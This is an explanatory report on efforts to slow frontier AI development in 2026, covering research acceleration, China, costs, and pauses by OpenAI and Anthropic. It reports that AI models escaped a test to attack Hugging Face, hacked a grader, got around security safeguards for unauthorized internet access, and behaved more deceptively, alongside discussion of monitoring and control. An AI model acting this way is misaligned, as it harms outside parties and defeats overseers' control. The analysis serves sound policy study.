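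METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, AI therefore accounts for roughly 0.72 of the extra 0.9. Without that help, Anthropic would progress at about 1.18 times its old pace, or 62% of its present pace. With the lower figure of 1.4, it would progress at 77% of its present pace. A waiting period that held back only the newest model would remove only part of AI's help, so these percentages suggest that it would slow Anthropic little today. The case for such a rule depends on how much more AI will speed up research during 2027.

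METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its successors without people, less than a year away. But the extrapolation assumes that models will soon be able to do the kind of work they failed at in Epoch AI's test. The relevant abilities are also getting harder to measure as they improve, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

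Anthropic has its own early-warning threshold for the automation of research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed that threshold. A slowdown that started only when everyone agreed the threshold had been crossed could start late.

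If the speed-up levels off at about twofold, progress would be fast but wouldn't keep accelerating, and a three-month lead would equal about six months of progress at the old pace. A follower would be unlikely to make a sudden jump, so a leader could slow down with less fear. Running at half speed would bring back the pace of 2024 and 2025. A compute cap would be more useful than a waiting period.

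### Whether China's leaders want the same prize

In 2017, China's State Council, or cabinet, issued a plan to make the country the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. The heads of some Chinese companies go further. Liang Wenfeng, who founded the developer DeepSeek, has said the company's goal is artificial general intelligence, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the ultimate aim was artificial superintelligence.

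Chinese policy puts more weight on using AI than on building the strongest model. The "AI Plus" plan, which the State Council published in August 2025, aims to bring AI into industry, science and public services. It targets uptake of AI devices and agents above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030, and has no comparable target for superintelligence. By mid-2026 there was no sign of the national AI project that *AI 2027* had predicted. The government also lets companies publish their best models for Americans to download, which would not be expected if it hoped to dominate through a secret lead.

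A shortage of chips would produce much the same behavior as a lack of interest in superintelligence, so it could also explain each of these observations. Companies with fewer chips can win customers abroad by giving models away, and cheap open models hurt their US rivals. A government that can't build the largest data centers might stress applications because it can succeed there. In January 2026, Chinese technology leaders played down their chances of overtaking the United States, and eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026) linked their caution to the compute gap.

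If China had a large supply of chips, how it used them would help show whether it is racing to superintelligence. If it used most of them to serve factories and hospitals, the case that it is racing would look weaker. But supplying the chips would be a risky test for anyone who thinks the race is real. The Council on Foreign Relations expects that with three million H200s, China could build some of the world's largest data centers, help its developers close the gap, and compete with American AI infrastructure abroad.

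The evidence so far suggests that several Chinese companies are aiming for superintelligence, while the state mainly wants economic growth and independence from foreign technology. The state's priorities could change quickly. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing makes opponents race, and their argument applies especially to a government that hasn't decided whether to race. American officials who describe AI as a contest for supremacy give the Chinese government a reason to treat it as one.

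If China's leaders are not racing, a slowdown by US companies would carry less risk of a hostile state reaching superintelligence first. Chinese companies would still narrow the gap, but with less government help and fewer chips than in *AI 2027*. A treaty might be harder to get, however, because leaders who don't expect superintelligence would see little danger in it and have little reason to accept inspectors in their data centers. Domestic rules would then make more sense as a first step than an agreement with China.

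### Money, and what a delay costs

Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. Part of the increase in the overall rate reflects Anthropic's growing share of the total, and would fade if Anthropic's growth slowed. Revenue pays for compute, which is used to build better models, so growth like this helps sustain the race even without new investors.

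Companies have also committed themselves in advance. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts how the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticised Anthropic for, among other things, its deals for $500 billion in compute. Amodei replied that the deals were ordinary business and came before the call for pacing. He also argued that Anthropic can raise the whole industry's standards far more effectively from the frontier. A company that believes this has a safety reason as well as a commercial one to keep up.

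The cost of slowing down depends on what rivals do. If revenue grows tenfold a year and a slowdown postpones that growth by three months, revenue at any later date is 44% lower than it would have been. With threefold growth, it is 24% lower. These figures are close to a worst case because a company that paces its research can keep selling its existing models and use some of the compute this frees up to serve more customers.

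A listed company must also consider its share price, which reflects profits far into the future. Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading on 19 November 2026, according to the Associated Press. If every future profit arrived three months late and investors discounted profits by 10% a year, the company would lose about 2.4% of its value, or $41 billion. If it permanently lost a tenth of its future market to a rival, it would lose $175 billion. This simplified comparison suggests that shareholders could lose much more if their company slowed down alone than if a rule delayed every company.

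Open-weight models make it more costly for a company to delay alone. Mozilla found that the best open model was three points behind the closed leader on one widely used index, at 60% of the price. A frontier company that paused for four months would be selling something its customers could get for less elsewhere. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip and AI industries, warned in August that cheap open models close to the frontier could turn AI into a commodity and cut the frontier companies' margins. A national rule would not remove this pressure unless it also slowed the Chinese developers.

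Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. This gives them somewhat more freedom than the directors of an ordinary company and protects a decision to slow down from some legal challenges, but it doesn't stop investors from selling their shares.

If funding ran out, AI development would slow without anyone deciding to slow it. Companies would order fewer chips, and a compute cap set at last year's level might no longer restrict anyone. Limits would be easier to pass, because companies would give up less by accepting them. But safety teams earn no revenue and could be among the first to lose staff, as in the UK government's Slow Burn scenario. In a slump, rules that reserve a share of compute or spending for safety would be more useful than rules that only limit speed.

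### Whether extra time makes AI safer

The most direct evidence on current risk comes from outside reviews of Anthropic. In August 2026 the company raised its rating of catastrophic risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", The Next Web reported. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues in part that its models probably lack strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment the company hasn't noticed is very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm from milder misalignment.

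Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, gave METR's view in October. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to alignment training and safeguards, and called Anthropic's report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment. After seeing evidence missing from the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. The review was fairly light because it relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions.

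If risk is low because models have limited capabilities, a slowdown prolongs the low-risk period by keeping models below the dangerous level for longer, even without any progress in alignment. But that benefit ends when the slowdown does. A slowdown makes the eventual superintelligence safer only if researchers use the time to learn something they would otherwise have learned too late.

It is hard to say how fast they are learning, because researchers have many measures of capability but no agreed measure of alignment. The change in Anthropic's rating suggests that safety work did not fully keep up with capabilities over those six months, though a more careful assessment could also produce a higher rating. According to The Next Web, OpenAI's chief scientist wrote in September that no lab had solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at full speed.

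There is also reason to expect alignment research to fall behind capabilities. METR found the acceleration on well-specified tasks, where a computer or a person can readily check the answer. Much alignment work is harder to check, because researchers have to judge whether a model is honest when it might be trying to deceive them. If capabilities now advance 1.9 times as fast while alignment research keeps its old pace, what used to be a year of capability progress takes little more than six months, and alignment researchers get only that long to keep up. Developers would have to slow to about 53% of their present speed to restore the earlier balance, or to 71% if the true acceleration is 1.4. AI probably speeds up alignment research somewhat as well, so a smaller slowdown might restore that balance, though it may not have been safe to begin with.

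More time also helps the people who check the models. Anthropic's report covered models up to 15 July and came out on 14 August. METR's misalignment review followed on 20 October, 97 days after the cut-off. At 1.9 times the old pace, Anthropic would have made about six months' worth of progress by then. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its assessment that abilities and tendencies may change suddenly with scale. A review that arrives two models late gives little protection against such a change. If development ran at half the speed, the same review would be only half as far behind.

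Extra time might still not lower the risk. A full stop would help little if alignment researchers learn mainly from the newest models. If the problem needs a decade of work, a few months would mostly postpone a disaster, which is an argument for a halt. If ordinary engineering is enough to keep stronger models safe, slowing down would delay their benefits and add little safety. METR's review gives little support to this last possibility, because it attributes the low risk so far mainly to the models' limited capabilities.

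## Slowdowns that companies and governments have tried, 2023 to 2026

The scenarios and models differ on whether a developer would slow down alone and how its rivals would respond. A few real cases, most of them from 2026, now bear on both questions. In each case, Anthropic or OpenAI acted without its rivals. Governments' main contribution has been a voluntary accord on safety audits.

### Calls and promises before 2026

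In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The Institute also called on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. No leading lab stopped. Elon Musk signed the letter and announced his own AI company, xAI, less than four months later.

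Amodei argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of that time couldn't act as coherent agents and weren't capable of much deception, so alignment researchers would have had little to study during it. He compares studying alignment on those models to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria, and thinks researchers can learn a great deal from current models.

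Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic delayed the release of its first Claude model by roughly six months because it was unsure how safe the model was. Claude came out in March 2023. Without the delay, it might have appeared around September 2022, two months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Anthropic gave up a chance to be first in a new market, but by late 2026 it had caught up with OpenAI at the frontier.

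Anthropic also promised to pause training powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. It withdrew that promise in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI kept a similar commitment in its Preparedness Framework, an internal policy that sets danger thresholds for its models, and had to act on it six months later.

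### Claude Mythos Preview and a two-month wait

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. Selected organizations could use it to secure their software, in a program called Project Glasswing. Epoch AI's review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, but that the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

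On 9 June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. The company's announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, describes safeguards that send some requests to a weaker model. The public waited about two months for this level of capability, which gave defenders a head start in repairing their software. A delay of that length is useful for repairs because people can find and fix many flaws in weeks, but alignment research may need years.

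The restriction limited who could use the model but didn't stop Anthropic from developing stronger ones or slow other developers. By early August, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that its next model might pass a critical threshold for cyberattacks. If Anthropic had planned to hold back for a year, a rival's progress could have ended the delay after a few months.

### The July statement

In July, 1,386 employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. It does not ask anyone to slow down yet. Amodei signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and a co-founder of Google DeepMind.

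Some signatories added personal comments that went further or expressed doubts. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted labs to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. Ilya Sutskever, who heads the AI company Safe Superintelligence, thought that pacing would work only internationally and that doing it badly could make things worse. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that no actor was willing to stop unilaterally, though OpenAI stopped part of its training within weeks.

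The statement committed no company to anything, so competition went on as before. But it made it easier for a company to slow down without seeming eccentric, because each leading US developer could now see that senior people at the others shared its worries. Companies in a stag hunt need to know this, but they also need to know what the others will do.

### The Hugging Face incident and OpenAI's August pause

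In July, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more advanced unreleased model escaped from an OpenAI capabilities test and reached the open internet. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reports that they attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, as a possible source of material to help them complete the test. Amodei describes a swarm of agents that attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the success of the group and tried to hack the system that graded them. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal.

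Anthropic and Meta also disclosed hacks by their models that summer. In those cases a person had given the model internet access, deliberately or by mistake, whereas OpenAI's models had broken out of a closed test.

On 7 August, OpenAI said it was slowing work on Astra, an unreleased model with unexpectedly strong coding and hacking skills. On 18 August, it described a wider set of measures. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited both the Hugging Face incident and the evidence about Astra as reasons. It said the incident had not involved Astra.

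The measures covered different parts of the company's work:

- **Training for release.** OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, on models intended for customers. This lasted two weeks, during which staff secured the research environments and expanded monitoring.
- **The largest planned run.** Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* quotes the company as saying that this run would wait until smaller ones had produced more evidence of alignment.
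- **Research on Astra and cybersecurity.** A significant amount of this work also remained on hold until it could meet a tougher security standard, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

OpenAI paused parts of its AI development over safety concerns for the first time, Fortune (2026) reported. Its own framework required a pause at the threshold it had reached, so a commitment it had written in advance worked at least once. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI would act on its own in the meantime.

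No rival joined OpenAI's two-week pause. Days earlier, Anthropic had insisted that its safety measures were solid enough that it didn't need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic also had little chance to match the pause, because it was over by the time OpenAI gave the details. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms keep pacing themselves because each can see what the other is doing. A pause that rivals learn about afterwards can't start that kind of cooperation, although it may make the next pause more believable.

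OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after saying it would slow the model down. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reports that the release brought large gains in science, coding and cybersecurity. On 8 September the company revealed that it had an unreleased model more powerful than Astra. The August measures may have made both models safer to develop, but they did not keep OpenAI from the frontier for long.

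Three days after the release, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published his warning about scaling at full speed. OpenAI had already paused once on its own by then, but his warning was about the whole industry, which that pause had barely affected.

### Amodei's three-step plan

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* later that month. He gave two reasons for changing his mind about the speed of AI development. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second was the Hugging Face incident, which showed him what a misaligned swarm would attempt. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could use a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, to take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

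His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order.

First, each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its training methods as well as its finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside some banks. This step comes first because outsiders could not otherwise verify that a company was pacing its development.

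Second, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked AI progress. Some of this coordination would be legally difficult, so Amodei says it needs government support. Third, the United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Anthropic committed only to the first step, and has since started working with embedded evaluators. That step does not slow AI development by itself, because a company could let evaluators in and continue at full speed. The second and third steps would slow development, but Anthropic can't take either of them alone.

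Amodei thought that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used the time to advance alignment. No slowdown that companies have tried has been nearly that long.

### OpenAI's second pause and a model it shelved

In September an internal OpenAI model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorized internet access, and the company delayed training its most powerful models, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Jakarta Post, 2026) reports that the model had exploited a configuration error and that its access was limited. The newspaper reported on 24 October that training had resumed, so the pause must have lasted about three to eight weeks, longer than the one in August.

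It also came only weeks after OpenAI spent two weeks securing its research environments. Either the August work was unfinished or it missed this kind of error. Short pauses give engineers time to fix known problems, but a more capable model may then find a different one.

OpenAI also dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, Reuters reported on 28 September in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model did not meet the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive than earlier models and had trouble staying within authorized tasks.

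GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, so customers waited a month or two longer than planned for a successor to GPT-6. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that stricter requirements are slowing its releases in general. Shelving a model differs from a pause because the company loses some of the work and money spent on it, but its researchers can move on to the next model immediately.

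OpenAI's decision to withhold one version resembles OpenBrain's choice in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, on a much smaller scale. OpenBrain lost its whole lead by giving up its best model, whereas OpenAI released a replacement within weeks. OpenAI's case suggests that a company will reject a model that fails an alignment test if doing so causes only a short delay. It provides little evidence about what a company would do with a model it couldn't quickly replace.

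### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of six companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that companies should set up for frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment during training and use. They should also ensure that models do not hack other systems.
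2. A separate internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator does the same.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees everyone involved and receives their reports.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord says it may eventually make sense to turn these measures into law, but it creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

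The accord is the only measure so far that nearly all the leading US developers have joined. It is also the weakest slowdown, because it sets no limit on speed. It could slow a company indirectly if an auditor found a serious problem and the board held back a model until staff had fixed it, but the company would decide whether to do so. Amodei, who signed, told reporters that the accord was only a start. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the White House adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility.

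On the day of the signing, OpenAI launched many products for more independent AI agents. The New York Times reported that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed safety warnings from inside the company months before its models first broke into other organizations' systems. The accord is meant to catch such failures by sending warnings to an independent committee as well as the executives. A committee with no legal duty to act might still side with the executives.

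Altman said that OpenAI would put off its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". The delay should reduce pressure from shareholders during a pause. But the company was reportedly looking for at least $30 billion from private investors, who would want a return too.

No Chinese developer signed, and the administration opposes a pause. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said three weeks earlier that the United States can't pause because the Chinese won't, and that nothing else would matter if they pulled ahead. Amodei notes that the White House has set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could give each government early warning of an accident in the other country, but it wouldn't require either to slow down.

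### Anthropic's training delay and waiting period

Anthropic's own slowdown became public on 30 November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors, and pacing. Amodei also announced several steps that Anthropic was taking without waiting for a law.

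Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. OpenAI's pauses had each followed an incident or a worrying test result. A delay before any incident can prevent an accident, but it is harder to justify to investors and staff because nothing has gone wrong yet.

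*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from frontier teams to safety work, including alignment. Customers could still use all its current models. The transfer might slow capabilities more than the six-week delay in pretraining does, because it takes people away from research that would otherwise have continued during that time. It also means more people can use the delay for safety work.

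The third measure is an experiment in which Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on improving the capabilities of later models. The measure will not slow the company until it finishes such a model. Amodei wants a law requiring everyone to wait 60 to 90 days, more than four times as long.

StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei's argument that the delay is very substantial because US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks would be most of a two-month lead. But this comparison is valid only if delaying one training run delays the whole company equally, and Lifland estimates that the delay sets back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. A commenter on the post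 replied that the delay was only one of several sacrifices, which also included moving researchers.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on the 4th, both during Anthropic's delay. Both companies had trained those models before they could have known about the delay, so the releases do not show how either company would respond to it.

OpenAI responded to the essay within hours with *People must remain in control of the future*. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared safety standards and limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They also called it imperative to keep building smarter AI. Lotz's account of OpenAI's essay mentions no matching delay or waiting period.

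### Do these calls serve the leaders' own interests?

Anthropic and OpenAI are asking for rules on an industry they lead, so critics suspect their motives. Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic's advocacy has brought accusations of hype and of regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to protect themselves from competition. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, says technology companies have a long history of saying one thing in public while paying lobbyists to work for the opposite.

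A leading AI company could gain from a slowdown in several ways. If a rule slows every company by the same proportion, the leaders stay in front. Audits and evaluators cost a small company a larger share of its revenue than they cost Anthropic. Amodei also wants the United States to keep its controls on chip exports, which hold back Chinese competitors. And when a company warns that its model is too dangerous to release, customers learn how capable the model is.

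Amodei partly concedes the first point. He says one advantage of coordinated pacing is that companies could do vital safety work without sacrificing their commercial position. He thinks this makes the proposal realistic, since companies would resist a rule that made them lose that position.

He answers the broader charge by saying that Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its lead for its mission. The delay of the first Claude model fits this account. Some of his positions are also hard to explain as self-protection. He wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he opposes letting companies escape liability just because they complied with AI regulation. A company seeking protection from competitors and lawsuits would normally ask for one weak national standard and legal immunity.

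Some Anthropic employees say publicly that the danger is real, and they criticize the company too. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned in September and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of racing to self-improving superintelligence. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, supported him and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Hubinger believes the company is trying its best but says it has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. These statements make it less likely that the warnings are only marketing, but they also strengthen Coxon's complaint, because the company is continuing anyway.

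Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls Anthropic's record mixed. Sometimes it makes sacrifices to do the right thing, sometimes it fails to do the right thing, and sometimes it has no choice. He is more worried about the strategy that Amodei calls a race to the top, in which Anthropic adopts good safety practices and competitors copy them to attract staff and customers. The strategy works best for a company in the lead, and Amodei admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. Anthropic therefore leads competitors to move faster as well as to adopt its safety practices, and Mowshowitz thinks those practices are still far from good enough to make up for the added speed.

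Sincere concern and commercial interest can lead to the same behavior. The model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues suggests that a company that lobbies for limits while buying more chips may be sincere about both. Its unilateral steps are better evidence of its priorities, because its competitors don't share the burden. So far, those steps have demanded little of companies of this size. Support for a rule that burdened the company more than its rivals, such as a compute cap on only the largest developers, would be stronger evidence.

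### How far a handful of short pauses can be a guide

Developers have slowed something down for safety in at least six cases.

| Case | What slowed | How long | What rivals did |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Claude, 2022–23 | Release | About six months | OpenAI launched ChatGPT |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | General release | About two months | OpenAI developed a model with similar risks by August |
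| OpenAI, August 2026 | Part of its training and research | Two weeks, longer for some work | Anthropic said it did not need to slow down |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Training of its most powerful models | Three to eight weeks | Anthropic called for pacing and brought in evaluators |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Release, with the model shelved | One or two months until its replacement | Anthropic signed the same accord on audits as OpenAI |
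| Anthropic, November 2026 | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra |

These cases disprove the strongest claim about competition, that no company will ever slow down alone. In 43 games of Intelligence Rising, no team delayed its most powerful AI because of immediate safety concerns, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed models that were much less powerful. The stakes may explain the difference. Players often faced the choice in the last turn, when the whole game was at stake, while the two companies expected to have another model to sell within months.

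Both companies also stayed at the frontier after a short pause. OpenAI slowed down three times in about two months and was still one of the three leaders in December. One would expect this if the pauses delayed its progress by days or a few weeks, and it is not evidence that a company could stop for six months during a takeoff without falling behind.

There is no clear case of one company's slowdown leading another to slow down. Anthropic said in August that it had no need to slow down, then delayed a training run in November. OpenAI's example may have influenced that decision, but Amodei's stated reasons were faster progress and the Hugging Face incident, which would have applied even if OpenAI had never paused. The Harris School's prediction that rivals respond to a credible commitment remains untested, because nobody has yet made a long commitment that outsiders could verify.

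It is equally hard to say how much time any of these measures gained, because that depends on when the company would otherwise have reached the same capabilities. When OpenAI slowed Astra in August, the planned release date was unclear, so nobody outside the company can calculate the delay. There is also no similar company that kept going to compare it with. Anthropic comes closest, but its research was accelerating for unrelated reasons.

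The timing of the pauses also makes their effects hard to judge. OpenAI slowed down when a model turned out to be unexpectedly capable or badly behaved, which tends to happen when progress is fast. A pause might slow progress a good deal and still leave it fast, so an observer might wrongly conclude that pausing has no effect. The effect on safety is hard to judge too, because OpenAI's second breakout happened after its first pause but might have been worse without that pause.

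Outsiders also see only the slowdowns that companies choose to describe, usually after they have started. The table would miss a developer that quietly postponed a training run for a month, and might include one that announced a delay it needed anyway, perhaps because chips arrived late. Embedded evaluators could help by recording how much compute went to research before, during and after a pause. Those records could show whether work had stopped or had only moved to another project.

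Anthropic's delay could be the first to provide such evidence, since the company already has evaluators inside and has named a month for pretraining to start. If pretraining starts in January, the evaluators could compare the company's security and alignment with what they were in November. If Anthropic postpones the run again while OpenAI and Google continue, the delay will show for the first time how long a leading company is willing to wait alone.

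## The dispute over slowing partly, racing on or stopping

None of the pauses in 2026 led to a wider slowdown, so people who worry about AI still disagree about what a careful company or government should do while others race. By the end of the year they were giving four main answers: stay ahead and slow down at the last safe moment, slow down now within one country, stop everywhere, or don't slow down at all.

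### Capability restraint

The first three answers all involve capability restraint, which Carlsmith defines as the ability to steer and hold back AI development when safety requires it. He lists two other abilities alongside it. Safety progress is the ability to learn how to develop each new level of capability safely, and risk evaluation is the ability to track how dangerous the next step would be. Restraint depends on the other two because developers need to evaluate risk to know when to hold back, and waiting only postpones the danger if they learn nothing in the meantime.

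Some people accept that AI could destroy humanity but oppose any serious restraint. Carlsmith replies that their plan amounts to dying in scenarios where survival requires a slowdown. He wants governments to "build the brakes" now, so that they can slow AI down if the evidence of danger grows.

He uses a two-country example to show why the right choice depends on the rival. Suppose the chance of extinction is 50% if one's own country rushes to build superintelligence first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. A country that expects its rival to rush does better by rushing too, because this lowers the risk from 60% to 50% and improves its position if humanity survives. A country that expects its rival to wait would raise the risk from 10% to 50% by rushing. This is a stag hunt, and it breaks down if one side doesn't believe in the danger.

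### Burning the lead at the last moment

Scott Alexander's *Against SURA* (October 2026) defends companies that stay in the race for the sake of safety. SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". Alexander defines it as the view that companies taking alignment seriously must stop even if their rivals continue, their employees should quit even if they work on alignment, and countries should restrict AI without waiting for others (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, 2026).

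Alexander calls any plan for a global pause Plan A and everything else Plan C, so his labels are broader than those in *AI 2040*. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A global pause would be best, but it probably won't happen.
2. Many of the futures that go well are therefore ones in which careful companies get through the race without a pause.
3. Those companies can make the difference only if they have a lead to spend on safety.
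4. A company that stops unilaterally gives up its lead.

He concludes that careful companies should stay ahead and save their lead for the most dangerous stage. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, describes how this would work in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). The careful companies would widen their lead, then agree among themselves to pause when AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent. They would put all their effort into making one AI safe and release it just before the other companies catch up.

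Mowshowitz thinks Alexander's strongest point is that most success may have to come without a global pause. *AI 2040* estimates the chance of avoiding a misaligned takeover at 72% with a verified deal, 40% if the leader burns its lead and 25% if everyone races. On these estimates, if a deal has a 10% chance of happening and the leader otherwise burns its lead, 83% of the good outcomes occur without a deal. If the careful companies instead stopped for good, leaving an ordinary race if no deal came, their example would have to raise the chance of a deal from 10% to about 39% to make up for the loss. If burning the lead gave a 30% chance of success instead of 40%, about 20% would be enough. The choice therefore depends more on how much safer a careful leader makes the race than on how dangerous the race is.

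That calculation assumes that a company which stops never starts again. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) considers this the weakest version of a unilateral pause. In Irving's version, a company stops training frontier models and moves the staff to alignment and products, then resumes training if other companies don't pause. It would risk losing part of its lead rather than its place in the race. Irving admits that the company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals were pausing too, and that companies seldom act on such evidence.

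Alexander's plan depends on difficult judgements too. A company has to know that its next model would be dangerous and how soon a rival will have a similar one. METR thinks Anthropic may already have passed one of its own warning thresholds, and unreleased models make a rival's position hard to judge. If a company's estimate of its lead could be wrong by a month, it can safely use only one month of an estimated two-month lead, and none of an estimated one-month lead.

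A lead that short is quite possible. In the pseudonymous post *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) infers from Anthropic's conduct that the company is following roughly this plan, and expects it to have less than a month of lead to use. CA23 thinks Anthropic has probably improved some competitors' safety practices, but still considers the strategy deeply flawed.

The careful companies would have more time if they paused together. If every leading US company joined, they would only need to stay ahead of Chinese developers. Alexander's second choice, after a global pause, is a pause among the most safety-minded companies, though he accepts that they might fail to agree on one.

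The plan could also speed up the race. Vitalik sees the plan as equivalent to the openly nationalistic argument that the good side should build powerful AI first. He judges a policy by what would happen if everyone followed it. If two developers each believe they are the careful one, both speed up to gain a lead, but neither gains one and both have less time for safety.

Alexander replies that people who hate war don't ask Ukraine to surrender, and that people who want nuclear disarmament don't ask one country to disarm alone. Pace (2026) quotes this reply at length in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* and answers with other comparisons. In one, a country races to stockpile enough nuclear weapons to cause human extinction, because it wants to get there before another country that is secretly doing the same.

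These comparisons differ in whether the better side's victory would be safe. Ukraine's army wouldn't threaten humanity if it won, but a careful company's superintelligence would if the company had failed to align it. Alexander's comparisons fit a company that is likely to succeed at alignment, and Pace's fit one that is likely to fail.

### Pacing at home

Amodei would start slowing down earlier, mainly through US law, to gain an extra year or two that he thinks could greatly reduce the risk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he argues that companies could slow down together without giving up the US lead. He rejects a halt because he thinks that it isn't feasible, that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, and that the benefits of advanced AI are too great to give up.

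The AI Futures Project objects that a year or two is not enough. Lifland reads Amodei's second essay as implying, though not stating outright, that domestic measures alone could probably make the risk very small. The project thinks reducing the risk that far would take many years, even with AI helping on alignment, and that the US lead over China is much shorter than that. It therefore thinks an agreement with China is probably necessary.

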